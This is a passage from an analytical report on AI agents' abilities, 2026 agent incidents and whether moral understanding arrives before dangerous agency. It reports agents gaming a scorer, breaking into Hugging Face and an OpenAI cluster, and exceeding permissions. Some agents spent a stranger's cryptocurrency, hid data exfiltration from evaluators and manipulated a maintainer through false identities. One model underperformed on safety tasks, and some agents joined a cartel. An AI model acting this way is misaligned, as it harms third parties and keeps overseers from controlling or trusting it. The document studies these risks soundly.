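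Because the scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, METR's finding is good evidence that Anthropic's models started improving faster at work that is easy to check, but weak evidence about their judgement.

### Why weak judgement and rapid progress are compatible

Researchers can use an agent whose ideas are mostly bad, as long as the ideas are easy to test. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten works. Testing shows which ones work, so nobody has to predict this in advance.

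This replaces judgement only where a quick experiment gives a clear answer. People still have to decide without its help whether a research programme is worth two years, or whether a new evaluation measures the right thing. In OpenAI's September records, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced. METR likewise found that Anthropic's human researchers remain in control and mostly use AI models as research assistants.

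Researchers value this arrangement even though the agents often fail, because checking a failed attempt takes a few minutes and a successful one saves an afternoon. In November, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff.

The need for human judgement could also explain why large gains for individuals produce smaller gains for the company. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews, and people are often wrong about their own productivity. Even if the estimates were right, the company would not progress 12 times as fast. If slightly more than half of the work became 12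 times faster and the rest stayed the same, all the work together would go about 1.9 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise that only to about 2.1, because the remaining human work would take as long as before.

OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck and predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and it isn't confident. The calculation also assumes that the human share of the work is fixed. More trial and error could reduce the need for good judgement, and better models could supply some of that judgement.

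Adding agents to a team does not guarantee a gain either. METR expects people who choose well when to use an agent to do better than people or agents working alone, but it also cites earlier experiments in which people with AI assistance sometimes performed worse than people without it. METR would learn a lot from an experiment comparing the same kind of research with and without assistance, but it considers such an experiment difficult to organise.

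These results make poor judgement in today's agents less reassuring, because a company's staff can supply the judgement while agents speed up work on a successor that may not need the help. The expenditure horizon offers one way to notice when agents stop needing human judgement. As long as agents run out of good ideas sooner than people do, there is a budget above which people produce better results for the money. If agents stopped running out sooner, there would be no such budget, and METR says that a lab where this was true of all its leading research would have automated AI research by many definitions.

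The same results don't show that current agents could carry out a long plan of their own against opposition, because people at Anthropic and OpenAI still choose the aim, discard the bad ideas and fund the experiments that fail.

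## What agents have done in the real world

Some agents have worked with much less human direction than those that assist researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI. A few ran shops or raised money with their developers' permission. In 2026, others went far beyond their assigned tasks, and the investigations that followed provided evidence about influence and coordination that METR's tasks could not have.

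### Agents with permission to act

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had to keep the shop stocked, set prices and avoid bankruptcy, much as agents do in the Vending-Bench simulation.

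Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a heavy loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. It was much easier to influence than a shopkeeper should be, even though its customers were only amusing themselves. People with a lot to gain from deceiving it would presumably have tried harder.

A second phase went better. According to a summary in AllMind's *Project Vend*, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools for tracking customers and stock, expanded to three locations, and added an AI boss called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable, with about 80% fewer discounts and half as many giveaways, but that the trial still exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy. Because the models, tools and management all changed, the improvement doesn't show how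 much better the newer models were at business.

The AI Village, run by AI Digest, sets broader goals. Since April 2025, it has given several models their own computers and a shared chat, and let them work towards a goal for weeks while the public watches. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. A later goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person, and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco. The agents had to decide for themselves how to raise money or attract a crowd, which few benchmarks require. But they had help from people, and nobody was trying to stop them.

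### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be beaten in the intended way.

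Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had turned a shared system into a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

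The agents were mainly trying to understand how OpenAI was scoring them. Within hours, they had worked out the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag. They hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. An AI classifier judged that, of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

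The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier. They broke into another company's systems, which did not improve their scores. An agent that misjudges its evaluators in this way would struggle with a plan that depends on knowing what its opponents can see.

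The agents' organisation was more impressive. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. It had taken over the project from another agent with the same exercise, which passed on its notes when it was running out of budget. Agents developed signals for pausing or vetoing one another's work, and some signed their messages to prevent impersonation.

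Agents also recruited others for experiments that would help the group but probably ruin the volunteer's chance of passing. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability was unlikely to achieve, even with a long time.

The group was often clumsy too. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Other agents overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to pause. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped to consider whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on because another agent had posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents that obey strangers so readily are easy to organise, but also easy for an opponent to direct.

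Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. A few refused to take part. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, and none of these agents did so.

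Most of the agents in the attack stopped early on 12 July, many of them at the same time, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. When Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, one mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait for the service to recover. Although the agents had planned elaborately for the scorer, they apparently hadn't planned for people shutting them out.

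However, other agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board at the start of the month without realising its importance, and agents had a new one within days. The agent that started the main board didn't know about the earlier ones. Because many similar agents faced the same problem in the same environment, the activity could start again without any agent planning for it to survive.

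### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a more direct attempt to influence people. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says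 that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

The agent identified who could approve its code, tried to change that person's mind and adapted when it met resistance. But it failed against a careful human, so the case is better evidence that an agent will attempt this kind of manipulation than that it can succeed.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort between 25 and 28 July.

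AISI says the agents acted this way to complete their task. A setup mistake led some of them to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs, an agent behaved similarly even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed that the people they contacted were real. The agents did not try to break out of AISI's test environment or attack its other systems.

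### Disclosures from October to December

Later disclosures involved more ordinary work. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions and obtained data from a state website without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

The same month, OpenAI published four cases from June. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report, one agent found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something its task required. It reasoned that the money was probably abandoned or that someone would steal it anyway. Another agent, assigned to search for public information, entered an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It kept its access after its changes to the system were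 undone and did not tell its evaluators what it had done.

A third agent found a way onto the internet from an environment where it knew web access was forbidden. It kept developing the method after it had found another way to answer, and even after it had finished the task. This is hard to explain as determination to complete the task, although it may have been a habit from training rather than preparation for something else.

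The November disclosures included behaviour that resembled sabotage. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions, but it isn't sure.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on programming tasks when they were presented as safety research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements on those tasks and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An AI system that wanted its successors to escape human control might do this. But Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that Astra considers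 the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits his explanation.

### Which requirements appeared

The table compares the two best-documented incidents with the six requirements for strategic agency. The entries are judgements based on the investigators' reports.

| Requirement | Hugging Face incident | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
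| Setting its own subgoals | Clearly present; agents started large projects that no human had requested | Clearly present; the agent chose to target a maintainer |
| Modelling and influencing others | Good at recruiting other agents, wrong about the scorer | Serious but unsuccessful attempt to manipulate a person |
| Gathering and budgeting resources | Agents pooled their work and collected credentials | Later agents reused accounts |
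| Judging with slow or unclear feedback | Poor; agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist | Little evidence |
| Avoiding irreversible errors under opposition | Poor; apparently no preparation for a lockout | Mixed; the agent hid its traces but set off an alarm |
| Staying coherent over long periods | Several days, with handovers between agents | About three days at most |

Agents showed influence, coordination and persistence outside simulations, although mostly in separate cases and for only a few days. None of these reports describes an agent with a long-term aim of gaining power over people. Some agents on the message board did start collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, even though they had no clear connection to the agents' own exercises. For a while, an agent that does this behaves much like one that seeks power for its own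 sake.

No agent showed that it could survive an organised response either. The agents in July had several days before anyone at OpenAI connected their activity to the attack, and the coordinators disappeared when their runs ended. Future agents may face better-prepared opponents. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that banks are limiting how long their agents can work, keeping passwords out of their reach and planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

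### How far to trust the case reports

People can only report the incidents they detect. OpenAI discovered three of its four June cases in August or September. The Indian Express article *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* describes several cases in which agents reached the live systems of Indian organisations. None of the organisations noticed, and the AI developers found every case during internal reviews. A clumsy agent is more likely to appear in such records than a careful one, so the lack of long secret plans in them is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had reliably checked every run.

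The number of incidents also depends on who counts them. By October, OpenAI's reporting page listed 19. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from various sources in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them (57%) combine overreach with deception. METR selected the cases for these features, so the list can't show how common the combination is among all incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

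Few of these incident counts come with the total number of runs. Nineteen incidents would be alarming in a thousand runs and much less so in a billion. AISI's report is unusually useful because it includes that total, but one evaluation can't show how often incidents occur in ordinary use.

The tests also made the behaviour more likely. AISI allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI ran its evaluation without many of its usual protections. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. OpenAI later tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This suggests the July behaviour would be much rarer in ordinary products,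 but a company with millions of users can still encounter rare behaviour often.

Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, which covers an OpenAI article from December, reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being assessed followed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. If that is generally true, incidents during evaluations may make agents' behaviour elsewhere look worse than it is.

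The main events of the attack are well supported, but even after a detailed investigation, the agents' motives are less certain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that investigators obtain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but they couldn't run experiments on the internal model. They had six days on site and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

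### Two readings of the incidents

On one reading, parts of dangerous agency are already appearing that task scores did not show. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times, says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time gave no reason to expect that hundreds of agents would divide up work, recruit volunteers and pass projects on to successors. A programming score would not have shown that an agent might invent several people to pressure a maintainer.

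The other reading is that agents with strong execution skills pursued a narrow goal too far. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to get a passing score on exercises they couldn't pass honestly. Training may have made this worse. Financiarul cites a hypothesis from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio that scoring programs had previously rewarded cheating that they failed to detect.

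The second reading better explains what the agents wanted. Almost all the evidence about their motives can be explained by a task or a scorer, without assuming a hidden wish for power. This reading explains less well why some agents gave up their own chance of success for the group, and why one kept developing its internet access after finishing.

The first reading better describes what the agents could do. Recruiting others and dividing up work would be just as useful to an agent with a more dangerous aim. The incidents therefore weaken the case for relying on software horizons as a warning, even if every agent was only trying to pass a test. They matter most for a takeover by many copies, where coordination could make up for each copy's weaknesses.

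The two readings lead to different predictions. If narrow goals are the main cause, incidents should become much rarer as developers remove impossible tasks and reward agents for stopping when they can't proceed honestly. OpenAI says it is now training its models to stop in such cases. The remaining incidents should occur mostly on difficult tasks and end once the agent finishes the task. More capable models might cause more damage in each incident, but they still wouldn't pursue goals beyond the task.

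If the abilities that make up dangerous agency are emerging separately, we should expect better task design to prevent fewer incidents. We should also expect incidents in ordinary work with solvable tasks, and single systems that start to combine abilities different agents showed in 2026. The clearest signs would be agents that hide their activity from people as carefully as they tried to hide it from the scorer, prepare for a shutdown before anyone attempts one, or pursue the same unauthorised aim from one task to the next.

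Researchers could test this by giving agents a shared message board and randomly assigning them solvable or impossible exercises. If only the agents with impossible exercises organised attacks, that would strongly support the narrow reading. Outside assessors may also be able to supply some of the missing figures for how many runs there were in total. ITPro reports that OpenAI has agreed to give METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. This access would let METR compare the runs that went wrong with the many that presumably did not.

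## Whether moral understanding arrives before dangerous agency

The hopeful argument is that AI systems will understand what people would object to before they can override those objections. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had some of that understanding and some of the abilities a takeover would require, so the argument depends on how far the understanding is ahead of the abilities and whether it makes the systems safer.

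### Who expects morality to come first

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that AI systems will understand morality before they become dangerous agents. They argue that human values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in a society shares and understands them. Scientists can divide a growing body of knowledge among themselves, but every child has to learn a society's values within a few years. They therefore expect AI systems to learn values early in training, and write that an AI that learns morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral as it gets more powerful". Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, reports that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, and says he is much more pessimistic.

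Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, makes the narrower point that GPT-4 usually does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. He expects that people will be able to ask its successors whether an outcome is good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an average person's. He is addressing researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had long warned that it would be hard to give an AI system a goal that is safe to pursue. In a 2017 talk, Soares cited the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI.

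In a footnote, Barnett guesses that MIRI thought specifying goals would be so difficult because its researchers expected AI systems to understand language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, when it would be too late to use that ability to make them safe. He quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's, who concedes that neither of them predicted AI would command language as well as GPT-4 does before it could match people in general science. In this case, at least, an ability that helps with safety arrived earlier than experts had expected.

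Barnett's argument requires moral understanding to arrive early enough for developers to use it. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Belrose and Pope's argument also requires the AI system to adopt the values it learns, which is a much stronger claim.

### Knowing a value and being moved by it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks giving a system accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory, and shaping its preferences is the hard part. The usual reason for treating the two differently is that training corrects false beliefs, for example about chemistry, when they lead to wrong predictions. Unwanted aims don't have to affect predictions, because a model that understands people perfectly can predict equally well whether or not it cares about them.

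Belrose and Pope answer that gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score, can change every part of the model. If some parts were devoted to a secret plan to kill people, they argue, gradient descent would tend to repurpose them for the task. This is a good argument against a plan that wastes effort, but a weaker one against a system that scores well because it is hiding a different aim, since gradient descent then has no error to correct. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks raises a more ordinary worry, that training on people's approval could instil the aim "thumbs-up pressed" instead of "human happy". The two aims lead to the same reward until the system finds a way to get approval without making anyone happy.

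Some evidence suggests that what a model learns early is hard to change later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues in which language models resisted further training and drifted back towards tendencies from pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. This finding would strengthen Belrose and Pope's argument if models pick up good tendencies at that stage. But the training text also includes fraud, cruelty and many stories about AI systems that turn on people, and bad tendencies could be just as persistent.

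In the discussion below Barnett's post, one critic compares asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. The call is easy to program, but nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others reply that a stranger on the phone lacks context and thinks more slowly than the system, whereas a language model inside the system shares its knowledge and can follow its reasoning. They are right that built-in advice would be much better informed, but the system would still have to request that advice and act on it.

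Vojta Kovarik, another participant, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks current language models do care about people's preferences, and that the hard part is getting powerful systems to care robustly. Such a system would have no aims that compete with those preferences, would do more than maximise approval, and would continue to care as part of a long-running agent. If he is right, a model's good behaviour in a short conversation is weak evidence of how it would behave in a week-long task. Longer tasks would then put more strain on a model's values as well as its abilities.

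### What the moral tests have found

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced ETHICS, an early benchmark of moral judgement, in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (2020). Crowd workers supplied the correct answers, which the language models of the time could only partly predict. In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from The Ethicist, a column in *The New York Times*. This supports the first premise of the hopeful argument, that language models already judge everyday moral cases well, if "well" means in a way people approve of.

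Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, studied whether moral judgement improves with scale. The study used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car has to endanger one group or another. An earlier project had collected 40 million human decisions on these dilemmas. Takemoto gave thousands of the dilemmas to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages, how many there were and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it shifted a model's choices when everything else stayed the same. The distance *D* between these nine results and the human averages measures how far a model's preferences are from people's.

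Larger models were closer to people, and the distance fell roughly according to a power law in the number of parameters, *S*:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Ten times as many parameters cut the distance from people by about 21%, so halving that distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, and this helped small models most. Model size explained about half the variation, although Takemoto had to rely on outside estimates of the size of proprietary models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), which covered fewer models, found a weaker relationship between size and closeness to people among open models. There, the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was closer to people than the three-billion-parameter version.

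Takemoto describes moral judgement as scaling slowly, while METR's software horizon has doubled every few months. This counts against an argument that relies on dangerous abilities growing more slowly than moral judgement. But moral judgement could still have come first if models were fairly close to people in it from an early stage and improved slowly after that. The hopeful argument is much safer if it rests on moral judgement having started higher than dangerous abilities, rather than on it growing faster.

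*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning instead of verdicts. In some of its 1,000 dilemmas, a person asks for advice, and in others the AI system has to decide for itself. For these dilemmas, 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 criteria for a good answer, such as mentioning a particular person the decision would affect. A language model checks which criteria the tested model's written reasoning meets. Across 14 models, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but only 48% of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning missed that students who rely too much on an AI chess tutor might play worse in their next tournament.

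Under *MoReBench*'s standard scoring, the largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families compared. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

Moral scores also depend on language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in several languages and found that larger models tended to score better, though one with 27 billion parameters beat one with 70 billion. Larger models did not consistently have smaller gaps between languages. An AI system could understand what people would object to when working in English well before it could in Hindi, so moral understanding may not arrive on a single date.

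### Whether moral tests have the same weaknesses

Moral benchmarks share several validity problems with agent benchmarks, including how to decide what counts as a correct answer. The Moral Machine includes the victims' social status and physical fitness among its nine factors. To the extent that people favour the rich and the slim, a model without that preference would score as further from human preferences. Takemoto's measure is therefore reasonable for testing whether a model can predict people's judgments, but poor for testing whether it would identify when those judgments are wrong. Similarly, Dillion and colleagues measured how good the advice seemed to readers, who can rate persuasive advice above wiser advice.

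Moral benchmarks also make it clear that there is a moral question. They present the dilemma, usually with the relevant facts in a few sentences, just as METR's tasks supply the agent's goal. An agent repairing a database has to notice for itself that a file contains someone's medical records. It could answer every test question about privacy correctly and still not consider privacy while working. The agents in the July attack did often notice the moral question, but that case was unusually obvious.

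It also isn't clear that moral tests agree with one another. Takemoto found steady gains with size, whereas *MoReBench* found none until it corrected for length. *MoReBench* scores also had almost no correlation with scores on mathematics, programming and general reasoning tests (coefficients between about −0.25 and 0.22). Moral reasoning could be a separate ability with its own curve, as premise 3 requires, or the score could partly measure how fully a model writes out its thoughts. With only 14 models, the correlations are too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations. Comparing *MoReBench* with other moral tests would be more informative than comparing it with mathematics tests.

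The quality of a model's written reasoning also doesn't predict the quality of its final response well. In *MoReBench*, the correlation between the two scores was 0.47 with the length correction and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant. The connection between a model's moral reasoning and what it does as an agent several hours later may be even weaker.

Reports on recent models give further reason for caution. thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, the kind of common sense that Barnett thought GPT-4 had largely mastered. This is one commentator's opinion, based partly on users' complaints, and some of the users he quotes disagree. He also reports that Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of a test of professional work, four times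 the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Understanding of what people want evidently doesn't improve evenly from one model to the next, and different tests can give opposite impressions of the same model.

### Why the curves cannot simply be compared

Premise 3 would not be easy to check even with perfect tests, because METR plots its horizons against release dates, whereas Takemoto plots moral distance against model size. Converting Takemoto's results to dates would require knowing how quickly the leading models have grown, and their developers don't publish the sizes. Release date did not improve Takemoto's predictions once the analysis included size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend over time would be hard to detect.

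The shapes of the curves are also misleading. A moral test score has to flatten as it nears 100%, while a time horizon can keep doubling. This makes moral understanding look mature and agency look like it is just taking off. But METR's results would flatten too if plotted as success rates on tasks of a fixed length. With the slope used earlier (β = 0.6), a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on about 77% of one-hour tasks. Quadrupling the horizon to 16 hours raises the success rate to 92%, and quadrupling it again to 64 hours raises the rate to 97%. Moral scores can likewise look exponential when plotted as error rates, which halve each time if accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%.

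Neither curve has a natural threshold, so which one arrives first depends on the thresholds someone chooses. Suppose the best model scored 80% on a moral test in 2024, 90% in 2025 and 95% in 2026. The table compares these invented scores with the actual software horizons and METR's trend.

| Moral understanding means | Dangerous agency means | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on the test (2024) | A one-hour horizon (early 2025) | Moral understanding |
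| 95% on the test (2026) | A one-hour horizon (early 2025) | Dangerous agency |
| 95% on the test (2026) | A one-month horizon (mid-2027, if the trend continues) | Moral understanding |
| 99% on the test (around 2028–2029, if errors keep halving yearly) | A one-month horizon (mid-2027, if the trend continues) | Dangerous agency |

Nobody has shown that any of these thresholds is right. A one-hour software horizon was clearly not enough for a takeover, since models passed it in 2025 and no takeover followed. A moral score of 99% may be impossible, because people disagree about some of the cases. But it is not an absurd standard for an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day, since an agent scoring 95% would misjudge 50 in every thousand.

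*MoReBench* shows how hard it is to set a human standard for moral reasoning. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning about 30 of its dilemmas, and their texts averaged 0.53 or 0.55 out of 1, depending on which conclusion they argued for. A model can therefore score far below 1 and still match the experts on this test.

The order also matters less if the interval is short. The number of doublings between the best models' reported horizon of about 40 hours and METR's one-month horizon of 167 hours is:

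log₂(167 / 40) ≈ 2.1

Two doublings take a little over seven months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 14 months at METR's original rate of seven months per doubling. So an ability that begins to grow late, or stays far behind for years, can still arrive soon after the one that started first. Someone who judged the danger by how long models took to reach a 40-hour time horizon would expect much more time than the trend implies.

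Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% would add seven to nine months at the faster rate, because METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, a gap of two to two and a half doublings. A one-month horizon at 80% would then be roughly 15 to 17 months away. These are extrapolations about software, and Fithian's results give little reason to assume that the scale behaves the same way between a week and a month.

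### What follows if the benchmarks are valid, too generous or beside the point

Suppose first that software horizons measure strategic agency well. Models already answer ordinary moral questions about as well as people, and on the current trend they won't reach the one-month horizon until mid-2027. The hopeful argument is then right that everyday moral judgement arrives before dangerous agency, but only by months. That might be long enough for a company to change how it trains its next model, but it is probably too short for governments to negotiate and enforce a treaty. The benchmark would at least help people estimate when dangerous agency will arrive.

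If the benchmarks overstate strategic agency, dangerous agency will arrive later than they suggest. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work at OpenAI would add about a year and a half to the seven months above, which puts a one-month horizon on real tasks more than two years away if the gap stays constant. This is the most favourable case for the hopeful argument, but moral tests probably overstate moral understanding too, because, like the benchmarks, they tend to use tidy cases and announce what they are testing. If an AI system's grasp of morality in real work also lags its test scores by two years, both dates move back and their order stays the same. Naam's critique helps the hopeful argument only if moral scores carry over to real work better than software scores do.

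If the benchmarks miss strategic agency altogether, premise 3 offers no evidence about whether it arrives before or after moral understanding. Software skill could rise slowly whether a system learned to manipulate people years ago or never will. Moral scores can't settle the order either, because they measure only one of the two abilities. That would take direct evidence about strategy, which is uneven. Meta's Cicero won people's cooperation in Diplomacy in 2022, long before software horizons reached an hour, but agents in 2026 still made elementary mistakes about what their evaluators could see. Some parts of strategic agency therefore seem to have arrived before competent moral reasoning, and others after it.

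The existing evidence best fits a mixture of the last two cases. Horizons overstate how reliably agents do real work, and they leave out influence over people, which has developed partly independently. If so, the hopeful argument could be right about a single system that needs every ability at once, because it could not take over until the last of those abilities developed. The argument would be much less reliable for takeover by many copies or through automated research, where other systems or people can supply what one system lacks.

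### Whether moral and strategic judgement share an obstacle

So far, "moral understanding" has mostly meant predicting how people would judge an ordinary case. Models can learn this from an enormous number of examples, because people constantly praise and blame one another in writing. Reflective moral judgement is harder. It includes noticing a consideration that everyone has missed, or deciding between two plausible principles. No program can check the result, and a community may need decades to decide that it was mistaken.

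Strategic judgement also lacks quick feedback. The models' weak results on METR's evaluation-design and philosophical-argument tasks are consistent with this being a shared obstacle. If it is, training methods that overcome it should improve both kinds of judgement at about the same time. Models would then have everyday moral understanding well before dangerous agency. Reflective moral understanding, however, would arrive at about the same time as dangerous agency, when people would most need an AI system that could recognise an unfamiliar kind of harm.

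There are reasons to expect strategic ability to develop before moral understanding. Developers can score strategic decisions by profit, even if the result arrives late, and they can simulate a year of running a company in a few hours. Customers will also pay for an agent that negotiates well. There is no comparable measure of whether a model resolved a moral dilemma correctly. Developers could instead reward a model for meeting the criteria in *MoReBench*. A model trained this way might become wiser, or it might learn to mention every consideration that philosophers tend to list.

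Moral philosophy has an advantage over scheming as a subject for language models to learn, because its arguments are public and most of the famous ones are in the models' training data, whereas successful schemers rarely publish their methods. On *MoReBench*'s separate test of ethical theories, models scored about 65% when reasoning as Kantians or utilitarians and about 57–58% when reasoning from virtue ethics or contractarianism (the view that morality consists of rules self-interested people would agree to). *MoReBench* suggests that the first two may be easier because academic writing discusses them more. If so, the models' skill depends on how much people have already written about a topic, and it may be poorest on the new questions that powerful AI systems would raise.

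The two abilities also overlap, which is easy to miss if we only ask which arrives first. A model that gives better moral advice probably also knows better what to hide and which excuses its developers would accept. Early moral understanding therefore makes one component of dangerous agency arrive earlier too, and its net effect depends on how the system uses it.

### What early understanding is good for

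Moral understanding may arrive before dangerous agency but not govern what agents do. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack identified the objection to their own conduct and went ahead, as did Claude Opus 4.8 when it joined a cartel in Vending-Bench Arena. Waiting for better understanding would not have prevented either case.

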